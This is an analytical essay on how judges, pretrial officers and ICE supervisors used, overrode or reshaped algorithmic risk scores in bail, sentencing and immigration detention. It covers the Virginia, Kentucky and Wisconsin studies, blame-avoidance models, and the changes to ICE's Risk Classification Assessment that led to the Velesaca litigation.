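Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The tool counted youth as a sign of risk because younger people reoffend more often. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool, but that judges systematically departed from it in their favor.

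Those overrides look like mistakes when judged only as predictions, but an override at sentencing may be a disagreement about what the sentence is for. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think a long sentence would be unjust. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city are legally allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or offend, whereas sentencing judges also weigh punishment and deterrence.

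Virginia judges were also more lenient than the tool toward married and employed defendants. The tool's influence on judges declined over time, as the Kentucky law's influence had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges always followed the tool's recommendations to divert people from prison. Sentences became shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption fails if judges had imprisoned people because of warning signs that the score left out.

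### Outcomes that nobody observes

The same difficulty affects checking whether overrides are mistakes. Courts learn what defendants do after release only if a judge releases them. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would have released 70 of those 80, plus 10 whom the judge jailed. If 9 of the 70 missed court or were arrested again, the algorithm's failure rate could be anything from 11% to 24%, depending on what the 10 jailed defendants would have done, so the judge's 15% could be better or worse.

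Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences between judges. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random among judges working at similar times, so different judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and for those judges very few outcomes were missing.

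The first step was to plot each judge's release rate against the share of that judge's released defendants who got into trouble. Extending the line through these points to a release rate of 100% estimates the share who would have gotten into trouble if judges had released everyone. This estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing.

Repeating this for other score cutoffs gave a curve showing how the algorithm would have done at each release rate. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own rate. For instance, they compared a judge who released 90% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 90% with the lowest scores. This keeps strictness from counting as error. A judge who jails more people than the tool recommends, but ranks them in the same order, does exactly as well as the algorithm.

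Finally, they corrected for chance, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

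The last figure is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half. The 90% is firmer, with a standard error of 6 points, but it still depends on extending those lines. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. In a more cautious version that extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, the share was at least 87%. The result also held when they counted only violent arrests, which makes it less likely that the judges were sensibly ignoring missed court dates to concentrate on dangerous people.

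### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. That share is uncertain too, but the differences between judges do not seem to be due to luck, since a judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict results in the second half. Counting overrides would not have identified the better judges, who overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors in the formula.

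The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information outside the formula. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of trouble. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones gave more weight to the defendant's race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, addiction and finances. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

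On these estimates, requiring every judge to follow the tool would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the few who had noticed something real. A bad override is also not necessarily dishonest. A judge may sincerely but mistakenly believe that an out-of-state address means a defendant will flee, and may have had no view of the case before reading the report.

### Direction, race and a recent crime

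A pattern of overrides might prove more about motive than a single override, but the pattern in the mid-Atlantic city does not clearly show that judges had already made up their minds to release people. Judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain and only 12% of recommendations to release, but the tool recommended release about five times as often. Out of every 100 defendants, judges therefore jailed about 10 whom the tool would have released and released about 9 whom it would have jailed. They also had other possible reasons to reject recommendations to detain. The tool recommended detention for some people charged only with misdemeanors, and under the law, judges were supposed to release most defendants.

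A judge who accepts more or less risk than the people who set the cutoff could override the tool in only one direction without having decided any case in advance. One-sided overrides are therefore weak evidence of a prior decision unless the judge's tolerance for risk also changes from one defendant to the next.

Differences by race are harder to attribute to a judge's general strictness, because a strict judge should be equally strict with everyone who has the same score. Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In Virginia, Black defendants received harsher sentences than others with the same score. Pruss writes that the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in release, although Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

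Geography may explain part of that conflict. If judges in mostly white counties followed the new law more closely than judges elsewhere, the statewide figures would show a racial gap even if each judge treated every defendant alike. Comparing defendants before the same judge would remove this effect. Defendants with the same score may also differ in ways that a judge can see but the formula doesn't include. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, addressed this problem in New York City by using the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk in each racial group. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from unequal treatment of people who posed the same risk.

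The most telling pattern in these studies appeared after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that person. Angelova and colleagues found that over the judge's next four shifts, release rates in unrelated cases fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points, returning to normal by the fourth. Most of the extra detentions were of people the tool had recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants. For white defendants they fell by less than 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

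A single violent crime gives almost no information about the next defendant, and if judges had learned something lasting from it, their release rates should not have recovered within days. The researchers think the crime was simply on the judges' minds. Albright suggests instead that judges feared public scrutiny if another release went wrong. Either way, something other than the evidence about the defendant influenced the decision, so any reason the judge gave, such as "flight risk", would have been incomplete. The pattern is still consistent with judges who were in a harsher mood but had not decided before they opened each file.

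### When the judge and the score agree

Overrides are also an odd place to look for judges using scores to justify decisions they have already made, because such a judge needs the score to agree. A judge who rejects a score takes open responsibility for the decision. Agreement often happens by chance. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released 83% of defendants and the tool recommended releasing 84%, so a judge who ignored the report and released 83% of people at random would have matched the recommendation about 72% of the time. The real judges matched it 82% of the time. Some of the extra agreement must come from judges reading the same criminal records that went into the score.

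Experiments can test whether a risk score influenced a decision or merely matched it. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people predicting reoffending changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The participants were not judges deciding real cases. In a field trial with real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose in which of 1,891 cases the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but seeing it made no significant difference to how often they wrongly released or wrongly restricted defendants, overall or by race or gender.

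One would need to compare that 70% with how often judges who had not seen the recommendation made the same choice to learn how much of it the score caused. The score had no clear effect on errors, which suggests that it changed few decisions, or that it improved decisions about as often as it worsened them. The trial could also have missed a small effect. If the two groups were of equal size and the outcome occurred in about 30% of cases, a trial this large would reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points but could easily miss one of 3.

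The Wisconsin results also contrast with the finding that 90% of judges did worse than their algorithm. In a later analysis of the trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the score's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges made on their own, especially by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Overrides in Dane County may well have improved decisions, so whether a judge should defer depends on the tool as well as the judge.

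Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that the evidence does not show judges relying on them too heavily. This counts against widespread automation bias. But their review does not cite the Kentucky studies, in which a recommendation changed decisions considerably, at least for a time. The mid-Atlantic judges also followed the advice to some extent, and their release rate was about 14 percentage points lower where it switched from release to detention. Immigration officers depart from their detention scores but also respond when the recommendations change.

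None of these studies can identify a judge who had already decided and then welcomed a matching score, because in the data that judge looks the same as one who was persuaded by the score or one who never read it. Judges in Pennsylvania told Pruss that they routinely ignored their sentencing tool, which counting how often judges and scores agreed would not have revealed. A randomized trial can show how often scores change decisions on average, but not whether the score changed the decision in a particular case. Finding that out would require the judge to write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided before the hearing, from a report that gave them the score, the charges and the defendant's race together.

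## Why officials cite some scores and not others

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) concludes that judges cited advisory risk scores when doing so eased some pressure on them and ignored the scores when it did not. Bail records show what the tool advised and what the judge did, but not what the judge said about the score in court. Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and averaged 52 minutes. Esthappan also observed the Midwestern court for 50 hours.

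### Caseload, law and public scrutiny

The caseload was one pressure on judges, since a hearing typically lasted about five minutes and some judges got the file only as the case was called. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said that when he hadn't had time to prepare, he opened the file and went straight to the score. With more time, he would look for what had produced a high score and decide whether he agreed. Judge Williams doubted some of the interview answers behind her court's scores, but still found a score helpful if it was very high or very low. This selection is sensible because a middling score is probably about as common among defendants who will cause trouble as among those who won't, so a judge learns little from it.

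The law also put pressure on judges, who must impose the least restrictive conditions they can while protecting the public. Many relied on a score when it matched their own view of how serious the charge was, and otherwise relied on that view. Judge Garcia, for example, dismissed the high score that a long criminal record had produced for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. Judge Miller advised following the tool for anyone "you're going to give a [recognizance bond] to", meaning release on a promise to return, because Miller considered the data more accurate than a judge's gut. Taken literally, that means consulting the score after deciding on release, although Miller may only have meant that scores work best in minor cases.

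Judges also worried about public reaction. Those in the Southern and Western courts stood for reelection, and several judges feared news coverage of a released defendant who went on to hurt someone. Judge Hall said that when a victim wants the defendant locked up, judges sometimes use a score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". They tell the court that the score and the statute guide them, and then set bond.

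Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge declaring that the day's decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When a score was unwelcome, judges habitually said "despite the" score and added a brief moral judgment of the case. The opening declaration therefore gave every decision some of the tool's authority, including those that went against the score.

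Hall's admission shows that judges cite scores as reasons for their decisions, but not that they decide before seeing the scores. If Hall released someone partly because of a low score, he could truthfully cite it, though he might still be using it to play down his own part in the decision. He did not say whether he would have released the same defendants if their scores had been high.

The study also relies on judges' descriptions of their own habits, and the 34 who did not take part may behave differently. Esthappan did not count how often judges cited or dismissed scores, or measure the effect on who went to jail, and suggests analyzing court transcripts to find out. The missing count matters because Esthappan argues that judges used scores to legitimize harsh decisions, but Hall, the most candid judge, described using one to justify a release.

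Another study comes closer to showing that the decision came first. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that were early users of the Public Safety Assessment, the score tested in the Wisconsin trial. The judges who were most enthusiastic about the score recommended it for less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they tended to see it as confirming a decision they had already reached. One of them said he would override it if the defendant had known mental health problems or faced a weapons charge. If a judge treats agreement as confirmation and always finds a reason to dismiss disagreement, the score can make the judge more confident but never change the decision.

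### Adjusting the score before the judge sees it

Judges choose whether to mention a score, but other court staff help produce it. Pretrial officers interview defendants (usually in jail), fill in the risk tool and write a report for the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in this work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend hearings.

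Virginia's tool assigns points to facts about the defendant and converts the total into a risk level. A grid then combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. Some of these facts depend on the officer's judgment. One officer counted a defendant as employed if the person worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual lists drug treatment "in the past" as a possible sign of drug abuse without saying how far back to look. Two officers could therefore give the same person different scores even if neither wanted a particular result.

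Another officer did steer the result. If a defendant was near the cutoff between the two recommendations, the officer would "go back and play with it", changing the entries for employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually did not, but when it did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the benefit of the change if it seemed legitimate.

This is a plain case of cueing, because the officer sees one output, tries another and picks between them. The officer may well have wanted to be fair to people whose answers were open to interpretation. But a judge who received the final recommendation would think it came from the formula, when in these borderline cases it was the officer's opinion. Riley quotes one officer who did this and doesn't estimate how many others do.

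Virginia also lets officers openly override a recommendation with a short written justification, though state guidelines say they should do so in no more than 15% of cases. Officers can get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without recording an override. In a jurisdiction with no formal procedure, the head of pretrial services built a rapport with the judges, brought cake to their meetings and arranged for them to receive narratives written by her supervisors with the other paperwork.

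Riley distinguishes these practices by whether rules govern them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break an explicit rule. A limit on formal overrides covers only the most visible practice, so it could push officers toward the less visible ones. A low official override rate may mean that officers accept the tool's recommendations or that they change them in ways nobody counts.

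Defendants can also end up without a score. Officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff reported defendants as having declined an interview to avoid arranging one. A public defender told Riley that if a defendant was noted as uncooperative, prosecutors and judges could hold it against them. In that case, jail staff who never consulted the tool would still have affected how the court sees the defendant.

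An earlier study, *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009), found similar behavior elsewhere in 71 interviews with criminal justice professionals. They used their discretion to soften effects of risk tools that they considered discriminatory, but they also liked the tools because apparent objectivity made decisions easier to defend to the public. These attitudes are compatible but awkward together, because a person who adjusts a score to make it fairer still benefits from the impression that no one has changed it.

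*Algorithms in practice* (2017), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, compares courts with online newsrooms. Her research covered four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Workers in both fields found similar ways to minimize the influence of algorithms on their daily work, according to Stanford News (2017). Esthappan cites Christin's later work with Sarah Brayne on police and courts, along with work by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues, for the finding that court officers "criteria tinker", adjusting a tool until its output better fits their own assessment. In one Southern courthouse, judges saw the scores as a check on their discretion and effectively ignored them.

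### Advice that fits a belief

One explanation is that people trust a score more when it matches what they already think. Three survey experiments in the Netherlands tested for this selective adherence. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some participants learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

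The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the first and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference, so using an algorithm did not protect against the prejudice.

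The researchers found selective adherence in an experiment with members of the public. They then repeated the design with a larger group of 1,345 civil servants, who are a closer match for judges and pretrial officers, and did not find it. They suggested that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on a discriminatory algorithm. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the scandal from ordinary differences between civil servants and other people.

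Other research on advice from algorithms is just as mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reviews studies in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed the human alternative. In other studies, laypeople gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

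A judge can also follow advice mainly when it agrees with a prior belief without being biased. Suppose two judges see the same high score, which is three times as common among defendants who later miss court or reoffend as among those who do not. Before seeing it, one judge put this defendant's risk at 10% and the other at 40%. The score should raise the first estimate to 25% and the second to 67%. If both judges jail anyone whose risk is above 30%, the first will release the defendant against the score's apparent advice, and the second will follow it.

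Both judges have used the score correctly, even though each does what they would have done without it. The important question is whether they had good grounds for their starting estimates. The Dutch experiment identified a bias by changing the teacher's ethnicity, but a researcher interviewing a judge cannot hold everything else about a defendant constant.

### Blame for going against a recommendation

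Officials may also use scores selectively because they fear blame, whatever they believe about the defendant. Several pretrial officers in Riley's study said so. One cited "optics" as the reason for not recommending bond for people charged with child sex offenses, even though many had no criminal record. Another said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." That officer overrode recommendations to release people charged with rape, to avoid being blamed if one of them attacked someone else.

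McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of behavior mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their judge can mistakenly jail someone who would have caused no trouble, or release someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Suppose a mistaken jailing causes 1 unit of harm and a mistaken release causes 4. If the chance of trouble is *p*, the expected harm is 4*p* from release and 1 − *p* from jail. These are equal when *p* is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so a judge who wants to minimize harm releases anyone whose chance of trouble is 20% or less.

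The model then adds a personal penalty for a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain and turns out to be wrong. If this extra blame is worth 5 units, the judge's total penalty for a mistaken release is 4 + 5 = 9. The cutoff falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the judge would now detain a defendant with a 15% chance of causing trouble.

| What the judge counts, for a defendant with a 15% risk | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of jail | Choice |
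|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | Release |
| Harm plus blame for rejecting advice to detain | 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | Jail |

The judge's 15% estimate already takes the recommendation into account, so blame alone changes the decision. The judge avoids a personal risk, but the expected harm to everyone else rises from 0.60 to 0.85. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none, because the judge stops acting on what only the judge knows. They propose that a tool recommend detention less readily than if it were making the decision itself, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

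The same reasoning can favor release. If a judge normally expects 9 units of blame and harm from a mistaken release, but a recommendation to release would spare the judge 5 of them, the recommendation raises the cutoff from 10% to 20%. Albright explains in this way why Kentucky judges became more lenient when the legislature recommended leniency. The reasoning also fits Judge Hall, who could point to a score when a victim objected.

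A survey that Esthappan cites gives a hint of how much blame real judges expect, which McLaughlin and Spiess do not measure. In the survey, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, but 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. Some judges apparently follow advice they don't agree with, which a preference for advice that matches their own views cannot explain. They may do so to avoid blame, or because they think a common standard is fairer than their own opinion.

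A score can also change priorities by means other than blame. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes laboratory research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which risk scores changed how people weighed risk against other considerations. A judge who sees a risk score in every file may start to care more about risk, even without worrying about press coverage.

The mid-Atlantic judges rejected advice to detain far more often than advice to release. If fear of blame were the main influence, judges should find it much easier to reject advice to release than advice to detain because, as Albright argued, the public sees only mistaken releases. Esthappan's judges described the same imbalance. The mid-Atlantic judges' tool may have been too strict for fear of blame to outweigh their other reasons for release.

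Officials who want to avoid blame may also act differently from those who want to justify a decision they have already made. A judge who jails the defendant with a 15% risk score because of the recommendation has let the machine change the outcome, while a judge who cites a low score only to quiet a victim would have released the defendant anyway. Both may tell the court that they followed the risk assessment.

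Pretrial staff also shift responsibility. After prosecutors blamed officers for recommendations in domestic violence and child sex cases, one agency added a disclaimer to every report. According to Riley, it stated that the recommendations were generated automatically and did not reflect the opinions of anyone at the agency. The disclaimer is only partly true, because the tool relies on officers to decide what counts as a job or a history of drug abuse. An officer can attribute the recommendation to the computer, and a judge can attribute the decision to the recommendation, although both made choices that affected the outcome.

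### The case for ignoring a score

Some of the judges who dismissed scores had good reasons. Judge Garcia complained in an interview that the scores left out weapons, victims and juvenile records. Several months later, Esthappan watched her handle a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than usual. The public defender argued for release because the defendant's risk score was low. Garcia interrupted to order detention and said the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

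The Public Safety Assessment has the same gap. DeMichele and colleagues list its nine factors, which cover age, pending charges, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences, missed court dates and whether the current offense is violent. None of them records whether the defendant had a gun. A judge who knows about a loaded weapon would be ignoring evidence by treating the score as complete.

However, adding a factor that the formula omits would not necessarily improve the prediction. The assessment's developers looked for the factors most strongly associated with missed court dates and new arrests in records from several states and the federal courts. They may have left out whether a defendant was armed because the records did not include it, or because it added little once the other factors were known. A judge who assumes that armed defendants are more likely to be arrested again could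 be wrong.

The better defense is that a weapon can make a mistaken release more harmful, even if it does not make trouble more likely. Suppose a defendant has an 8% chance of causing trouble. With the values used above, the cutoff for detention is 20%, so the judge should release him. If a gun raises the harm of a mistaken release from 4 to 19, the cutoff falls to 5%, and the judge should detain him. The judge accepts the score entirely but still has a reason to depart from it, because the score estimates only the likelihood of trouble, not how much harm it would do.

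If Judge Garcia thinks the tool is unreliable in gun cases, she should distrust its high scores in those cases as well as its low ones. If she cited a high score against one armed defendant but dismissed a low score for another, she would be choosing scores by the result she wanted rather than by whether a weapon was involved. Esthappan describes her rejecting a high score in a drug case and a low one in a gun case. This shows that she departed from scores in both directions, but not whether she applied a consistent rule.

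Discretion works less well in practice than the best arguments for it suggest. Federal officers who supervise people after conviction may override a risk tool's classification because a formula cannot capture everything about a person. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied these overrides in *Risk Assessment Overrides* and found that they did not improve prediction. That finding contradicts officers who claim to know better than the tool who will reoffend, though it might be acceptable to an officer who overrides the tool out of concern for how severe a possible crime would be.

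## An immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

If officials keep overriding a risk tool, the agency that runs it can persuade them to follow it or change the tool's recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, which it began piloting in July 2012 and was using nationwide by the end of January 2013. The law requires ICE to detain some people it arrests, including those with certain criminal convictions. For many others, officers can choose between detention, release on bond and release under supervision. The tool was supposed to base that choice on the risk that a person would flee or harm someone.

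Most of what the public knows about the scoring comes from *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), by a law professor and a political scientist. When they requested the rules in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, replied that it had no such records. They sued and eventually received more than 1,700 pages, including the scoring tables and a history of changes. They had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors, but the department sent none.

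### Four possible recommendations

An ICE officer first notes any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious illness. The software checks whether the law requires detention, then calculates two scores. The public safety score comes mostly from criminal records and counts some charges that never led to a conviction. The flight-risk score originally came mostly from an interview. A false identity document added points, while a settled address or an American spouse subtracted them.

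The software converts each score to low, medium or high. At first, it recommended release if both scores were low and detention with the option of bond if either score was high. For any other combination, it made no recommendation and referred the case to a supervisor. It recommended detention without bond only for people whom the law required ICE to detain or who had returned after an earlier deportation.

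A supervisor always made the final decision, and had to explain in writing any override of the tool's recommendation. When the tool referred a case without a recommendation, the supervisor had nothing to override and so didn't have to write an explanation.

Even the tool's first version seldom recommended release, partly because a low flight-risk score required several ties to the community. Defense One (2018) reports that the tool recommended release in 0.6% of cases between July 2012 and December 2013.

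### Fitting the tool to its users

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. Drunk driving was a common reason. Some field offices detained everyone arrested for it, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In January 2014, ICE headquarters announced new scoring that would bring the tool closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated". Headquarters expected this to reduce overrides.

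ICE raised the score for a single recent drug possession conviction from 2 points to 4 and lowered the top of the low-risk range from 4 to 3, so a person with that conviction went from low to medium risk. If that person's flight risk was low, the tool now referred the case to a supervisor instead of recommending release. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based the changes on supervisors' decisions to detain people with criminal records, not on evidence that people rated low risk had committed new crimes after release. Some other changes were more lenient, such as scoring petty theft lower and giving family ties more weight.

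Agreement between supervisors and the tool means little after a revision like this. It may rise because the tool's recommendations were changed to match the supervisors' decisions.

Evans and Koulish also argue that ICE inflated the scores of offenses it wanted to prioritize. A drunk-driving charge added 7 points, the same as kidnapping, to the score used to decide whether to detain someone. It added far fewer to a separate score used to decide how secure a facility a detainee needed. They conclude that the 7 points did not reflect real danger, but this doesn't follow, because a drunk driver can be dangerous on the road without being dangerous in detention.

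The next revision is better evidence for their view. In February 2015, after President Obama announced new deportation priorities, ICE rewrote the flight-risk score to match them. Entering the country without authorization after January 1, 2014, now added 14 points, which was almost always enough for a high rating. ICE also stopped counting whether the person had previously fled from a deportation order, which makes the score hard to defend as a measure of flight risk.

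The same revision removed bond from the possible recommendations, so the tool now recommended detention without bond for people who would previously have received a bond recommendation. Supervisors could still set bond, but in New York City the number of cases in which they did so fell from 559 in 2014 to 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, according to *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), an analysis of ICE records by a political scientist and former American Civil Liberties Union lawyer. ICE was also arresting fewer people by then, and probably a different mix of people, but that could hardly explain a fall to one.

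### The same man before and after June 2017

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release as well. At the same time, it changed the tool to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases, according to national figures in Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025). In a statement quoted in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, ICE said it had removed release to "better align" its processes with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. In that explanation, ICE cited no new evidence about risk.

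Take a man who entered the United States without authorization in 2005 and has lived for two years at the same address with his American wife and child. He has valid identification and no criminal record. ICE arrests him after police charge him with driving without a license. The law does not require ICE to detain him.

Under the 2013 rules, the driving charge scores 2 points for public safety. His flight-risk score is −5, made up of −1 for living with family, −1 for the stable address, −2 for having an American wife and child, and −1 for identification. The later rules assign different points to the same facts.

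| Year of arrest | Public safety score | Flight-risk score | Ratings | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2 | −5 | low, low | Release |
| 2014 | 2 | −10 | low, low | Release |
| 2016 | 0 | −3 or lower | low, low | Release |
| 2018 | new scoring | new scoring | low, low (assumed) | Referral or detention |

ICE changed the flight-risk scoring again in 2017, so the last row assumes that the man kept his low ratings. In 2016, a supervisor who wanted to detain him would have had to override the tool and explain why, but in 2018 the supervisor could detain him without doing either.

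If he had entered in March 2014, the 2015 revision would also have changed the result. Before the revision, his score of −10 would still have led the tool to recommend release. Afterwards, the 14 points for recent entry would have made him a high flight risk, and the tool would have referred him to a supervisor.

### What officers and supervisors did

Hausman's declaration shows what happened to people in New York City whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight.

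| Year | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | Tool referred to supervisor | Tool recommended detention | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 0 | 95 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 96 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 44 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 31 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 24 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 19 | 158 (97%) |
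| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 62 | 8 | 67 (96%) |

Judging by the table, New York's decisions had begun to shift before the tool changed, although the declaration says that the change in the tool "precipitated" the shift. The tool made all 148 of its 2017 release recommendations before the June change. Only 36 people in this group got release or bond in the whole year, so ICE must have detained at least 112 of the 148, or 76%, against the tool's advice.

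Koulish and Evans (2020), the two researchers who obtained the algorithm, describe a similar sequence in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. In February 2017, the homeland security secretary issued memos telling officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Among New Yorkers whom the tool rated a low danger to the public, the override rate rose from about 15% that month to almost 40% in May. It dropped quickly in June because ICE had changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release, while detention became more common.

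In New York, the tool referred most of the lowest-risk people to supervisors without a recommendation, contrary to headlines saying that it now always recommended detention. Supervisors detained nearly all of them. In 2018, the tool made 440 referrals in the city, where only 46 people in total got release or bond, so supervisors detained at least 394 of those referred, or about 90%. Because the tool had made no recommendation in these cases, supervisors couldn't say they were following its advice.

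The national data are better evidence that the tool itself affected decisions. Hausman's later study compared cases shortly before and after June 5, 2017, and found that the share of people who got release or bond fell from around 10% to around 5%. The February memos cannot easily explain a sudden drop in June.

While the tool still recommended release, officers rejected well over half of those recommendations, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. After the change, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release. Since officers had already rejected most release recommendations, much of the drop in releases may have come from the cut in referrals, which left more people with a recommendation to detain. The study cannot separate the effects of the new flight-risk scores from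 those of the new recommendations.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers deferred more because they answer to supervisors, while judges are independent. Officers may also have agreed with the policy or trusted the software, and their decisions would look much the same whichever explanation is right.

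### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, sued ICE's New York office in federal court. They alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced policy of denying release to nearly everyone it arrested, even people who posed little risk. Neither named plaintiff was a typical low-risk case. Jose Velesaca had two drunk-driving convictions, which led an immigration judge to deny him bond. Abraham Uzategui had overstayed a visa and faced a petty theft charge. The plaintiffs sought an individual assessment of each person, after which ICE might still have detained Velesaca.

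ICE denied that the policy existed. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, said in a sworn declaration that officers considered each person's circumstances. He attributed the low release rate to the people ICE was arresting, since 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved a criminal conviction or pending charge. Government lawyers argued that the decision was "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". An ICE spokesman had told reporters the same in 2018, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. The spokesman also said that the tool could still recommend bond, but in New York it had not recommended bond in any of more than 11,000 cases since February 13, 2015.

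Judge Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction in the case, also known as *Velesaca v. Wolf*, on March 31, 2020. Without holding a trial, he found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the no-release policy existed. ICE had not shown that arrestees' criminal records changed markedly around 2017, so those records could not explain the fall in releases. He wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". ICE did not argue that a no-release policy would be lawful, so the dispute was mainly over whether the agency had one.

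The injunction barred the New York office from using stricter release practices than those it used before June 6, 2017. This was a weak standard, because by that date the office had almost stopped setting bond and was rejecting most recommendations to release. By early May, the two sides were arguing over how to carry out the order, and the government had asked Hellerstein to clarify or amend it.

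The parties settled in March 2022. According to Newsday, ICE agreed to consider release case by case, using factors such as community ties and criminal record. In March 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a motion accusing ICE of breaking that agreement. According to their figures, as summarized by Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), the New York office released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025. That is a detention rate of 99.8%, which implies roughly 500 people in total. Joe Biden was president for most of that period, so near-total detention was not confined to the administration that had removed the release recommendation.

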